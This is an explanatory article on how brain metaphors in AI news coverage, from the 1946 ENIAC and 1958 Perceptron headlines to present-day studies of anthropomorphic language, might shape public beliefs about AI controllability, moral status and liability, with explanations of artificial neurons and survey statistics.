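# Brain metaphors in news about AI and what the public and lawmakers believe about its risks

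## What a brain metaphor is and how its effect is measured

A brain metaphor is wording or imagery that presents an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a brain or as made of brain parts. News reports often use such metaphors, saying for example that a chatbot has neurons, that a company is building a digital brain, or that engineers have opened up a model to see what goes on in its head. This vocabulary has historical roots. Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple arithmetic units whose connection strengths come from training on data. The scientists who designed the earliest such units had nerve cells in mind.

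The wording matters for policy if it changes what readers, judges and legislators believe about controllability, moral status or liability. Controllability is whether people can direct, correct and switch off an AI system. Moral status is whether a being's interests count morally for its own sake. Liability is the legal duty to answer or pay for harm, which differs from the blame that survey respondents assign. Psychologists call it a framing effect when a change in wording shifts people's judgments while the facts stay the same.

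### The artificial neuron

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts set out to describe the activity of nerve cells in formal logic. They made five assumptions. A neuron either fires or does not fire. It fires only when a fixed number of its synapses, its junctions with other neurons, receive signals at almost the same moment. A signal at any inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The only significant delay occurs at the synapse, and the structure of the net never changes.

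A neuron with two excitatory inputs, A and B, one inhibitory input, C, and a threshold of two fires only when A and B are active and C is not. A alone does not reach the threshold, and C prevents firing whenever it is active. The neuron therefore computes the statement "A and B and not C". McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets of such neurons can reproduce a large class of logical statements, and they designed one net to account for an illusion in which a cold object, held to the skin for only a moment, feels hot.

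McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nervous systems learn, which their fifth assumption rules out. They therefore replaced a net that learns with an equivalent, fictitious net whose connections stay fixed, and warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

The unit in today's networks is a descendant of theirs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function, the activation function:

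output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2, the weights are 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3, and the bias is −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.0, and adding the bias gives 0.5. A common activation function, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.5. If the third input drops to 0, the total becomes −0.1 and the output is 0.

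Unlike the 1943 neuron, this one can output any positive number, and a negative weight lowers the total but doesn't automatically block the output. The larger change is that the weights can be learned, an idea that the 1958 Perceptron brought to public notice. In training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output, uses a calculation called backpropagation to find which small adjustment to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those adjustments. University teachers tend to caution students against the biological comparison at this point. Ellis (2024) notes in a course text that the electrophysiology of real neurons is "considerably more complicated", and according to lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, neural nets "certainly are not a model of how the brain works".

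### How far the comparison with the brain holds

Some resemblances between AI and the brain are deliberate. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report by neuroscientists and engineers, traces several standard operations in image-recognition networks to the visual cortex. It also compares attention, which language models use to relate each word to the words around it, to the way local circuits in the cortex adjust a response to its context. The differences are at least as large. Language models cut text into discrete tokens, most of them pass signals in only one direction, and their weights stay fixed after training. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes further differences, which the table summarizes.

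| | Brain | Artificial neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Abilities that evolution supplies, such as threat detection | Training on large datasets |
| Signals between units | Complex biochemical interactions at synapses | Simple operations such as addition |
| Learning | Self-organisation and changes in synapses | Backpropagation |
| Hardware | Neurons both store and compute | Chips keep memory and processing apart |
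| Energy | A few watts | Heavy use of computing resources |

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tried to measure how much more complex a real neuron is than an artificial one. They built a detailed simulation of one cell from a rat's cortex and trained artificial networks to imitate it, adding layers until the imitation was 99% accurate from one millisecond to the next. This took five to eight layers and, in most cases, about 1,000 artificial neurons. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Much of the complexity therefore comes from that receptor. London told Quanta Magazine, for *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), that the result does not make a real neuron exactly 1,000 times as complex as an artificial one. The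 study compares one model with another, as the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay pointed out, and real cells may be more complicated still.

Some researchers conclude that the comparison should be dropped. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the analogy between biological and artificial neural networks "not valid" because a biological neuron's signal is more than a single number and its learning is far more varied than backpropagation. The paper also argues that the shared name led people to treat a row of numbers in a matrix as an object, like the biological neurons that scientists can isolate and measure. A law researcher writing in The Conversation in 2022 compared the 1943 model of a neuron to the physicist's spherical cow, a simplification that happened to be useful for designing logic circuits and so left a misleading name behind.

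Defenders of the comparison mostly do not dispute this, but base their case on whole networks. Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019) explain that neuroscientists model the brain at many levels, from single cells in great detail to abstract information processing. On that view, a model can be useful even if its neurons are crude. Evelina Fedorenko, who studies the brain's language system, calls language models a "candidate model organism" in her statement for the workshop report, because no animal has human language and researchers need something they can take apart.

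The best evidence on this side comes from recordings inside the skull. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded from electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who were listening to a 30-minute podcast. They gave the same words to the language model GPT-2 XL and used each of its 48 layers to predict the patients' brain activity at different moments around each word. In a frontal language region, deeper layers best predicted later activity, with a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's depth and the delay at which it predicted best. This result is for words the model had guessed correctly, and the pattern did not appear in a region close to the early auditory cortex. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models deliberately trained to predict brain activity badly lost competence in grammar and meaning.

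Sceptics reply that such matches are too easy to obtain. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), brain data with the correspondence destroyed still yielded 83–92% of the usual score. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) put 146 model–brain comparisons through strict controls, such as random features with the same dimensions, and none passed them all. In one of Jia's three main datasets, though, one person's brain failed to match another's on a similar test, so a model's failure there is weak evidence against a match. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) takes a middle position. It found the match in Mandarin, English and French, but attributes it more to stable representations shared by models and brains than to identical computations. The review *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) interprets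 the evidence similarly.

The outcome of this dispute matters less for the three beliefs than it seems to. Even on the defenders' reading, the similarity between brains and models is in how they process language, which does not show whether a model resists correction, feels pain or should bear responsibility. A reader who draws those conclusions from the word "neuron" is relying on the metaphor.

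### Brain metaphors and human-like language

Brain metaphors are one kind of human-like, or anthropomorphic, language, which describes AI as having human abilities or states, such as thinking, knowing, deciding or wanting. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and Egede, 2025) defines anthropomorphism as attributing humanlike qualities to non-human objects or entities. Brain metaphors and mental verbs can appear separately or together. "The network has a billion neurons" is a brain metaphor without a mental verb, "the assistant wants to help" has a mental verb but no anatomy, and "the digital brain decided" has both. The technical term "neural network" is a borderline case because it began as a brain metaphor, but to an engineer it is simply the name of a thing. Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines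 and Computerising Minds*, suspect that this inherited vocabulary is the deepest source of confusion about AI.

Writers on AI often mix metaphors of the mind with metaphors of the brain. The law researcher in The Conversation looked at nearly 50 Australian law papers that used the term "neural network" between 2015 and 2021, and found that two-thirds of the explanations referred to the mind or to biological neurons, but did not count the two separately. The distinction matters because most experiments on AI wording vary human-like language. Even if the verb "decides" changes people's answers, the noun "neuron" may not.

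The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, sorts 55 analogies for AI into five themes: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for and what its effects are. It lists "brain" and "mind" separately under what AI is. The brain analogy points policymakers towards terms from neuroscience and risks anthropomorphism, while the mind analogy raises questions of consciousness and sentience. Maas holds that an analogy can only be more or less suitable for a purpose, not correct.

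### What a reader might infer

Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, describes how linguists have proposed that metaphors work. A metaphor highlights some features of its subject and hides others. It also has entailments, which are inferences that hold for the familiar thing and that people carry over to the new one. Someone who thinks of an argument as a war will expect attacks, defences and a loser. In the same way, thinking of an AI system as a brain might lead people to expect it to share features of a brain.

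Calling an AI system a brain might make it seem hard to inspect and liable to resist control, because nobody can read a brain from outside or rewrite it at will, and its owner has a will of their own. Maas's review lists opacity and loss of control under a different entry, "black box", so it is an open question whether brain wording suggests them too. The metaphor could also affect beliefs about moral status by suggesting that the system can feel, since brains are the one thing everybody agrees can suffer. According to Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, consciousness would bring moral status and perhaps rights. On liability, a reader might shift blame from the company to the system, because brains make decisions and people usually hold whoever decided responsible. However, employers and parents can also be held responsible for someone else's decisions.

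The same metaphor can also reassure readers, because brains are familiar. People teach and correct them and mostly live safely among them, and scientists know how to study them. Fedorenko argues that the efficiency and modularity of the human brain hold lessons for building safe AI. A headline about a digital brain could therefore make one reader more worried about losing control of AI and another less worried, and a researcher who predicts only alarm may miss the reassuring effect.

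### Survey experiments, null results and the Bayes factor

Researchers usually look for a framing effect with a survey experiment. They write two versions of a text with the same facts, one with brain wording and one without, and randomly assign each participant to read one of them. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, because people who choose to read about digital brains may already differ from those who do not. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, that engineers could switch the system off. Psychologists have long used this method to test metaphors for other subjects, such as crime.

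Researchers usually express the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the group averages differ by 0.3 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

A small study will miss a small effect. For two separate groups of n₁ and n₂ people, a rule of thumb gives the smallest difference that a study can usually detect, in standard deviations:

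2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The square root is the standard error, which is how much the gap between two group averages typically varies from sample to sample by chance. Under the usual 5% test, a gap is statistically significant when it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. A study has 80% power if it would find a significant gap 80% of the time. That requires the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8. With 100 people in each group, the square root is 0.141 and the smallest effect detectable with 80% power is 0.40. On the seven-point scale above, that is 0.6 of a point, which is a lot to expect from changing a few words. To detect an effect of 0.20, a study needs about 390 people per group.

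A null result, meaning no statistically significant difference, is therefore ambiguous. If two groups of 100 gave the same average answer, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.28 to +0.28 standard deviations, and real effects of wording could easily fall within that range.

The Bayes factor helps to tell "no effect" from "not enough data". It measures how much better the data fit the hypothesis that an effect exists than the hypothesis that there is none, or the reverse. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, used brain recordings to compare the timing of responses in two neighbouring parts of the frontal language region. The averages were 155 and 152 milliseconds, and the Bayes factor was 6 in favour of no difference. This means the data were six times as likely if the timing was the same, which they called moderate evidence. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses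 equally likely beforehand should now give "no difference" a probability of about 86%. A factor near 1 would have meant that the data did not clearly favour either hypothesis.

Papers may report a Bayes factor in either direction, so a factor of 6 for no effect is the same finding as a factor of 0.17 for an effect. The result also depends on how large an effect the researchers thought possible, because a hypothesis that allows for huge effects fits a tiny one badly.

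The significance test and this kind of Bayes factor both compare averages, so neither will detect an effect if a brain metaphor alarms some readers and reassures others equally. To detect these opposing effects, researchers have to ask participants beforehand what they think of brains and machines, and decide in advance which groups to compare.

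## The 1958 Perceptron headlines and the "electronic brain"

The first brain metaphors for computers spread through American newspapers in February 1946, when the US Army revealed a calculating machine called ENIAC. They returned in July 1958, when the Navy announced the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. No one ran a survey experiment on their effect, so the evidence consists of press clippings, engineers' protests and opinion surveys that began in 1963.

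### ENIAC and the "giant brains"

The Army paid for ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, to calculate firing tables for artillery. It weighed 30 tons and filled a room at the University of Pennsylvania. The mathematician Arthur Burks demonstrated it to reporters by having it add 5,000 numbers in a second and then calculate the path of a shell that would spend 30 seconds in the air. ENIAC took 20 seconds to work out the path, which would take a person about three days. The War Department's press release, *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), used the dry term "general purpose computing machine".

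Many headlines called ENIAC a brain. *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995), a study of the press coverage, lists examples such as "Army's New Wonder Brain", "Magic Brain" and "Computing Super-Brain". That June, Mechanix Illustrated printed a picture of the machine superimposed on a human brain. Of the 36 ENIAC headlines in Martin's lists, nine call the machine a brain, not counting "Brain Child", which refers to an inventor's idea. Martin chose the examples, so that proportion is only a rough guide. The New York Times, which ran the story on its front page (Computer History Museum, *The New York Times ENIAC article*), used the words "Electronic Computer". Time's reporter announced the "latest and greatest mechanical brain" but then told readers that "Eniac does nothing mysterious", because even the most complicated problem breaks down into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

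Edmund Berkeley put the metaphor in the title of *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), the first book on electronic computers for general readers. *This Day In Information* (2011) reprints a passage in which Berkeley calls ENIAC "he" and has him "earn his own living by electronic thinking". The book combines a brain metaphor with language that treats the machine as a person. It also discusses how society might control such machines, a question absent from the 1946 headlines.

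### Objections to the word "brain"

The engineers and scientists closest to the machines objected early to the term "electronic brain". Douglas Hartree, a British physicist who had come to Philadelphia to test ENIAC, described it in Nature in October 1946 as "an electronic calculating machine". The London Times then ran an article headed "An Electronic Brain". Hartree immediately wrote to the editor, and the paper printed his letter under the heading "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought".

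ENIAC's co-inventor John Mauchly explained the machine's limits most fully in a letter to a high-school student who had asked about doing algebra on a computer. He wrote that the machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", so a person must first work out which arithmetic it should do. He concluded that faster machines would increase the country's need for trained mathematicians. The War Department also cautioned that ENIAC did not replace original thinking. Co-inventor J. Presper Eckert played down the machine's novelty, pointing out that every component had been available 10 or possibly 15 years earlier.

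Alan Turing, who was designing a British computer, seems to have objected in 1946 to the belittling of people, whereas Hartree and Mauchly thought that the word misdescribed the machine. Turing rejected the idea that the machine could completely replace the human brain, and told a reporter that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". Four years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he defended the possibility of machines that think.

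These protests had little effect on the vocabulary. In April 1946 the Washington News published an article explaining that "electronic 'super-brains'" could not actually think, but it still used the term. That November a British government research department announced its computer as a "New Automatic Brain". In *Imagining the Thinking Machine*, the historians Natale and Ballatore study magazine articles on artificial intelligence from the 1950s to the early 1970s and argue that disputes over whether machines could think became part of the myth and helped to keep it going.

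### What Rosenblatt and the Navy announced

Frank Rosenblatt, the scientist behind the Perceptron, compared it to a brain himself. He was a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, and the Office of Naval Research supported his research. He wanted to understand how a nervous system learns to recognize things, and he described the result for general readers in the laboratory's magazine.

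Rosenblatt (1958) described a simple Perceptron with three parts. A grid of light-sensitive points connects at random to a layer of association units, and these feed a response unit that can answer 1 or 0. One set of association units pushes the response towards 1, another pushes it towards 0, and the set with the stronger total signal wins. A unit grows stronger whenever it is active, and the units on the winning side strengthen fastest. To teach the machine, an experimenter shows it squares while forcing the answer 1, then circles while forcing the answer 0. A new square tends to activate many of the units that earlier squares activated, so the 1 side usually wins. For a machine with 100 units in each set, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, the theory predicted a correct answer 92% of the time for shapes the machine had seen and 85% for new ones.

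The Perceptron had not yet been built when the Navy held its press demonstration in Washington on 7 July 1958. Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM 704, a $2 million computer that belonged to the Weather Bureau. According to The New York Times, the simulation learned to tell left from right after fifty attempts. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) recounts that the newspaper's story ran the next day on page 25, under the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". The story reported that the Navy expected a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". On 13 July the Times followed up with "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*.

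Rosenblatt (1962) later blamed some of the scientific hostility to the project on the newspapers, which he said had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and singled out an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He also admitted that the early reports' lack of mathematical rigour was another cause. His complaint about the press is only partly fair, because in 1958 he had spoken of building conscious brains that could copy themselves "on an assembly line" (quoted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*). The magazine article promised a machine that responds "like the human mind" and set a diagram of the Perceptron beside one of the brain.

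The article also included cautions that the headlines left out. Rosenblatt listed ways in which the Perceptron was simpler than a brain and warned that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future". The boldest claim, that a Perceptron could sort an unfamiliar world into meaningful classes without a teacher, rested on a theorem about a modified design that was still being tested on a computer. Without a teacher, the original design drifted into giving the same answer to every input. Writing for fellow scientists, Rosenblatt (1958) referred more guardedly to "a hypothetical nervous system, or machine".

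Even so, journalists did not invent the brain comparison. In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt insisted that the Perceptron was first a model of the brain and only secondarily a device for recognizing patterns. Some scientists accepted the project on those terms but quibbled over the name. The statistician I. J. Good, for example, thought "Conceptor" might suit it better, since Rosenblatt wanted a machine that would "form new concepts" (Good, 1959).

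### Did the headlines create the belief?

Martin first argued in "The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine" (1993) that press coverage had shaped what the public thought computers were, and adapted much of that article for the 1995 paper on ENIAC. The 1995 paper uses 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, taken from an archive of court papers from a later lawsuit over ENIAC. The archive included the personal papers of Mauchly and of John Atanasoff, another computer pioneer. Martin assumed that the clippings were representative, but those kept by inventors and lawyers may well contain a higher share of striking headlines than the newspapers of the day did.

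Martin sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs in the headlines into categories such as brain, robot, calculator, intelligent and infallible, and generally left out the articles because casual readers often see only the headline. This matters in at least one case, because the New York Journal-American ran a headline about an "Army 'Robot Brain'" but corrected it in the article with the War Department's caution about original thinking.

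For public belief, Martin relied on surveys by other researchers:

| Survey | Conducted by |
|---|---|
| 1963 | Lee |
| 1971 | American Federation of Information Processing Societies and Time magazine |
| 1981 | Morrison |
| 1991 | Turnipseed and Burns |

Martin reports that all of these surveys found "a significant number" of people who still thought of computers as "awesome thinking machines". These people agreed that computers can think like a human being, that there is no limit to what they can do, or that machines can seem smarter than people. Martin's 1995 paper gives no percentages, and the share can vary widely depending on the statement. Among Canadians questioned around 1972, 14% felt that computers could think the way humans can and 16% credited them with intelligence, but 53% saw almost no limit to what they could do. Readers could take "thinking machines" in Martin's summary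 to mean any of these beliefs.

Most of the survey statements use human-like language rather than brain metaphors. The exception is "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening", where the researchers supplied the metaphor themselves. Agreement with that statement cannot show that people had picked up the word from newspapers, or that they would have found a "calculating machine" less frightening.

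Martin points out that the survey answers repeat what newspapers had been printing for the previous 20 years, which suggests that the press shaped public beliefs. In the 1940s almost nobody had encountered a computer, so people had few other sources to explain what one was. But the answers would also match the coverage if journalists and readers had both drawn on older ideas, such as the robots of science fiction. Martin compares the 1946 photographs of small people inside a vast machine to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927).

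The timing doesn't help separate these explanations. The earliest survey came 17 years after the ENIAC headlines, and none measured beliefs before them. Martin did not compare people who had read about an "electronic brain" with people whose newspaper had written about a "calculator", although the 1946 papers differed enough that such a comparison was conceivable. In the years between, people also saw computers in films, on television and at work. Yood, a researcher who went through IBM's archives from the 1950s and 1960s, told Penn State that computers seemed threatening because of "lots of little things" rather than any single factor. These included the studies that companies carried out before buying a computer.

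Martin calls the headlines "a major factor" in public perception for decades in the paper's introduction, while in the review of earlier research Martin endorses the weaker view that the press contributes to attitudes but is not their primary cause. The clippings and surveys fit the weaker view, but they would fit a very small effect just as well. Martin's suggestion that the image of the thinking machine may have slowed the acceptance of computers at work depends on the same kind of evidence.

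### What people hoped and feared

Coverage of ENIAC was mostly hopeful. Mauchly looked forward to better transport, clothing, food processing and weather forecasts, and a cartoon in a Philadelphia newspaper showed government officials waiting for the machine to solve a problem of prices and wages. The fears that followed were mostly about work. In the film *Desk Set* (1957), a new computer fires an entire research department, and *Man and Machine in the 1960s* describes intense public concern over automation in that decade. Still, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) reports that a majority of Americans in a national survey thought computers were improving life.

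The headlines hardly mentioned loss of control. Even the Los Alamos newspaper that called ENIAC a "mathematical Frankenstein" in 1946 was admiring its speed and freedom from error. In his article, Rosenblatt presented it as an achievement that his machine would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", by which he meant without a teacher. The clearest warning came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued in 1960 that a machine able to learn might act too fast for people to intervene and might pursue a goal they had specified badly. His argument depended on speed and learning, so it would apply equally to a machine that nobody called a brain.

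On election night in 1952, a television presenter and a newspaper critic in effect blamed a computer for a delay its programmers had caused. The CBS network was using the computer, called UNIVAC, to forecast the presidential result. The network's head of news, Sig Mickelson, later recalled a decision to "humanise" the machine so as not to put off viewers, an example of human-like language meant to reassure. With about 5% of the vote known, UNIVAC forecast a landslide for Eisenhower. Its programmers distrusted the forecast because the polls had pointed the other way, and they held it back for two hours. It turned out to be almost exactly right. When no forecast appeared, the presenter joked that the computer was "very impolite", and the New York Times critic Jack Gould complained that it had "refused to work" as efficiently as a human being.

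Moral status attracted even less attention. The Navy and Rosenblatt both spoke of machines conscious of their own existence, but the Times story listed consciousness alongside walking and talking as something the device would do, and did not consider what people might owe a conscious machine. *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025), a book of poems, includes an interview reworked from the press coverage, in which a reporter asks Rosenblatt what the Perceptron cannot do and he answers, "Love. Hope. Despair."

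## How today's news describes AI, and what the public says it is like

Martin judged what the press called ENIAC from 48 articles. Researchers can now search billions of words of news by computer, and a large American survey has asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like". Nearly all the counts of news language cover human-like descriptions of AI in general, so the evidence on brain metaphors specifically comes mainly from pictures and the survey.

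### Mental verbs in the news

Jeanine Aune and Jo Mackiewicz of Iowa State University expected journalists to routinely write about AI as if it were a person. For *Anthropomorphizing Artificial Intelligence* (November 2025), they worked with Matthew Baker and Jordan Smith to search a news corpus of more than 20 billion words for mental verbs, such as "learns", "knows" and "needs", paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT".

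They found few such pairs. "AI needs" appeared 661 times, about once in every 30 million words, and "ChatGPT knows" appeared 32 times. Aune told News From The States that this was "the exact opposite of what I was expecting".

Many of these uses did not make AI sound human either. "AI needs electricity" no more implies a mind than "the car needs petrol" does, and a columnist who writes that AI needs regulating is talking about what governments should do. "AI needs to understand its users" comes closer to describing a person. Aune and colleagues found that even "learns", read in context, did not always present the technology as a person.

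Most of the 20 billion words are about other topics, so the rate per word makes the pairs look rarer than a reader of AI news would find them. Dividing by the number of sentences in which AI is the subject would be better. Still, 32 is very few for a product that newspapers have covered constantly since late 2022.

### What a verb count misses

Brain metaphors are mostly nouns, so a search for mental verbs paired with "AI" can miss them. "The company is building a digital brain" contains no mental verb, and its subject is the company. The search would also miss the term "neural network".

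Some of the boldest headlines are missed in the same way. DeVrio and colleagues quote "A Stunning New AI Has Supposedly Achieved Sentience". The headline attributes feeling to a machine, but its verb, "achieved", is also used for things unrelated to minds, such as sales targets.

Journalists also use many other names for AI, such as "the chatbot", "the model", "Claude" or simply "it", and a search for two terms finds none of these. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), which scored the wording of public discussion about language models in health, had to add its own keywords to an existing list of AI terms.

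The largest gap in the evidence concerns pictures. An article on the website of HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, observes that an image search for "AI" returns mostly human brains in bright blue, and asks why a machine should have a brain. The article doesn't count the pictures that newspapers print, but picture editors search for images too and may find the same ones. A picture of a brain is a brain metaphor even when the article below it is soberly worded. AIhub reports on a workshop that set out to examine such imagery along with the wording, drawing on Better Images of AI, a project concerned with how pictures affect public understanding.

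### Why other researchers find far more

Shardlow, Williams and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*. Human coders read a year of research abstracts from a leading language technology conference, along with news articles from the same period, and found some human-like description of AI in 88% of the articles and 74% of the abstracts.

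Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. Aune and colleagues counted pairs of words, while Shardlow and colleagues counted whole articles, and one human-like phrase is enough to put an article in the 88%. If 1 in 20 sentences about AI used human-like wording, independently of the others, an article with 40 sentences about AI would have a 0.95⁴⁰ chance, or about 13%, of containing no human-like wording. About 87% of such articles would therefore contain at least one human-like sentence.

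The rest of the gap comes from differences in what each method counts as human-like. Coders can recognise nouns, job titles and whole comparisons, which a list of verbs leaves out. They may also count expressions that an engineer would consider plain technical terms.

Automatic scoring gives a third answer. Several research groups use AnthroScore, a method that hides the AI term in a sentence and asks a language model which pronoun would fit the gap:

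score = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

Here P is the probability the model gives each word. A score above zero means the sentence reads as if it were about a person. If the model gave "he" and "she" a combined 30% in "___ is a teacher" and "it" 10%, the score would be log 3, or about 1.1. For "___ is a calculator", the model would give "it" a much higher probability than "he" and "she" combined, so the score would be negative.

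*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied this score to research abstracts. The share with at least one human-like sentence rose from 5% to 11%, far below the 74% that human coders found in another set of abstracts. The differences between the two sets are hardly enough to explain so large a gap. Papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had some of the highest rates. Reporters often describe this research as looking into a model's brain.

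In one thesis, *When Algorithms ‘Think’* (Verwilghen, 2025), two methods picked up different kinds of news language that describes AI as human-like. The thesis divided this language into established, behavioural, cognitive, emotional and social types. Verwilghen used dependency parsing on 8,062 articles, with a program working out the grammar of each sentence to identify which noun is doing what. This picked up active phrasing in which AI does something. AnthroScore, used on 919 articles, picked up subtler and more metaphorical cases. Usage also varied between news outlets and between AI systems.

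| Study | Material | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aune and colleagues | News corpus of over 20 billion words | Mental verbs with "AI" or "ChatGPT" | "AI needs" 661 times, "ChatGPT knows" 32 times |
| Shardlow and colleagues | One year of news articles | Articles with any human-like description, as judged by coders | 88% |
| Shardlow and colleagues | Conference abstracts from the same year | Abstracts with any human-like description, as judged by coders | 74% |
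| *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* | Research abstracts | Abstracts with at least one sentence that AnthroScore rates as human-like | 5%, rising to 11% |
| Verwilghen | 8,062 and 919 news articles | Five types of human-like language, by two methods | Each method found different forms |

None of these figures is a count of brain metaphors. AnthroScore would probably score a plain comparison with a brain as non-human, because "it is a brain" is a more natural sentence than "she is a brain". Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) arranges metaphors from the literature by how human they make AI seem, from "calculator" at one end to "golem", the clay figure of Jewish legend, at the other. Such a scale treats human-likeness as a single quantity, which makes a brain hard to place because it is a human organ but not a person.

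### The Associated Press guidance

The Associated Press, an American news agency, publishes a stylebook that many newsrooms follow. Since August 2023 the AP has advised against language that gives AI tools human characteristics, because they have no thoughts or feelings even when their answers give that impression. This advice applies more directly to "ChatGPT thinks" than to "digital brain", though a strict editor could use it to cut both.

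Aune and colleagues suggest that this guidance may have kept their numbers low. That is plausible, but the totals alone can't confirm it. A better test would compare wording before and after the agency issued its advice in August 2023, both in newsrooms that follow the stylebook and in those that don't. ChatGPT had been public for about nine months by then, so there is earlier coverage to compare.

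Aune and Mackiewicz themselves see flaws in strict bans on particular words, because judging context is harder than counting words. An article in Stuff, a South African technology magazine, gives more flexible advice. It accepts that writers need metaphors for AI, but recommends that they follow each one with a short explanation of what the system does and does not do, and that they qualify phrases such as "AI decides". The article warns about the effect on policy, because readers who are told that AI "feels" may conclude that the law should treat it like a citizen, and those told that its intelligence is superior may think it natural to accept its authority.

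Others object to the name "artificial intelligence" itself. In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie complain that the media let companies set the vocabulary. They cite research in which people expected more competence from "artificial intelligence" than from "decision support systems" or "machine learning". They concede that technical descriptions mean little to the average reader, but don't think this excuses journalists. The Associated Press rule would not resolve their objection, because a reporter who removes every "thinks" and "knows" still has to write "artificial intelligence".

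### What Americans say AI is like

The best evidence that people think of AI as a brain comes from a survey that let them choose their own metaphor. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) recruited about 1,000 Americans a month between May 2023 and August 2024 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They asked for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and told participants that accuracy did not matter. They disabled copying and pasting and discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt, which left 11,790 metaphors.

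To sort the answers, the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program grouped similar answers into 50 clusters. The team then discussed the clusters and merged them into 20 metaphors. About a fifth of the answers fit no cluster, and the researchers assigned these to the nearest metaphor only if they were similar enough to it.

"Tool" was the most common answer, given 1,233 times. "Brain" was second with 1,187, or 10.1% of valid answers, followed by search engines with 9% and assistants and robots with 8% each. Only 57 people, or 0.5%, gave an answer like "thief", though the word is in the paper's title.

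The figure for brains is approximate because the researchers sorted answers by meaning, not by word. For example, they put an answer calling AI a computerized evolution of the human mind under "computer". Still, the examples they print under "brain" all use the word. One respondent wrote that AI is "like an electronic brain", the phrase that annoyed Hartree in 1946. Others called it an external brain that helps to solve problems, a floating brain that has knowledge and is "just there", and a "Mediocre result of human brain cloning".

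None of the seven printed brain examples mentions losing control of AI. Respondents expressed that fear under other headings, where they compared AI to a runaway train, a tame wolf and a golem that turns on its creator. The brain examples also don't suggest that AI can suffer, and one describes a human brain that "operates without emotions". The researchers chose these seven answers, so they are only an illustration, but they show that people can call AI a brain and mean only that it is clever.

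Cheng and colleagues call their sample nationally representative, but their own tables give reason to doubt this. People aged 65 or over made up at most 2.7% of participants in any month, although they are more than a fifth of American adults. About two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with a little over a third of adults. The 10% is therefore better evidence about younger, educated people who are at ease online than about the whole country.

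Some school pupils, like some American adults, compare AI to a brain. *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, a study of how pupils describe generative AI, includes "human and brain analogies" among its themes. One pupil wrote that AI is like a brain because it collects data and makes it meaningful.

### Who compares AI to a brain, and how far they trust it

Cheng and colleagues list the top three metaphors for each combination of gender and ethnic group. "Brain" ranks first for Asian women and Black men and third for Black women. It is not in the top three for white, Hispanic or Asian men, or for white or Hispanic women. These rankings must show which metaphors a group used unusually often, not which it used most, because "thief" ranks second for Hispanic women though only 57 people in the whole survey gave that answer. The paper also discusses gender, ethnicity and age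 separately, and does not single out "brain" for any of them.

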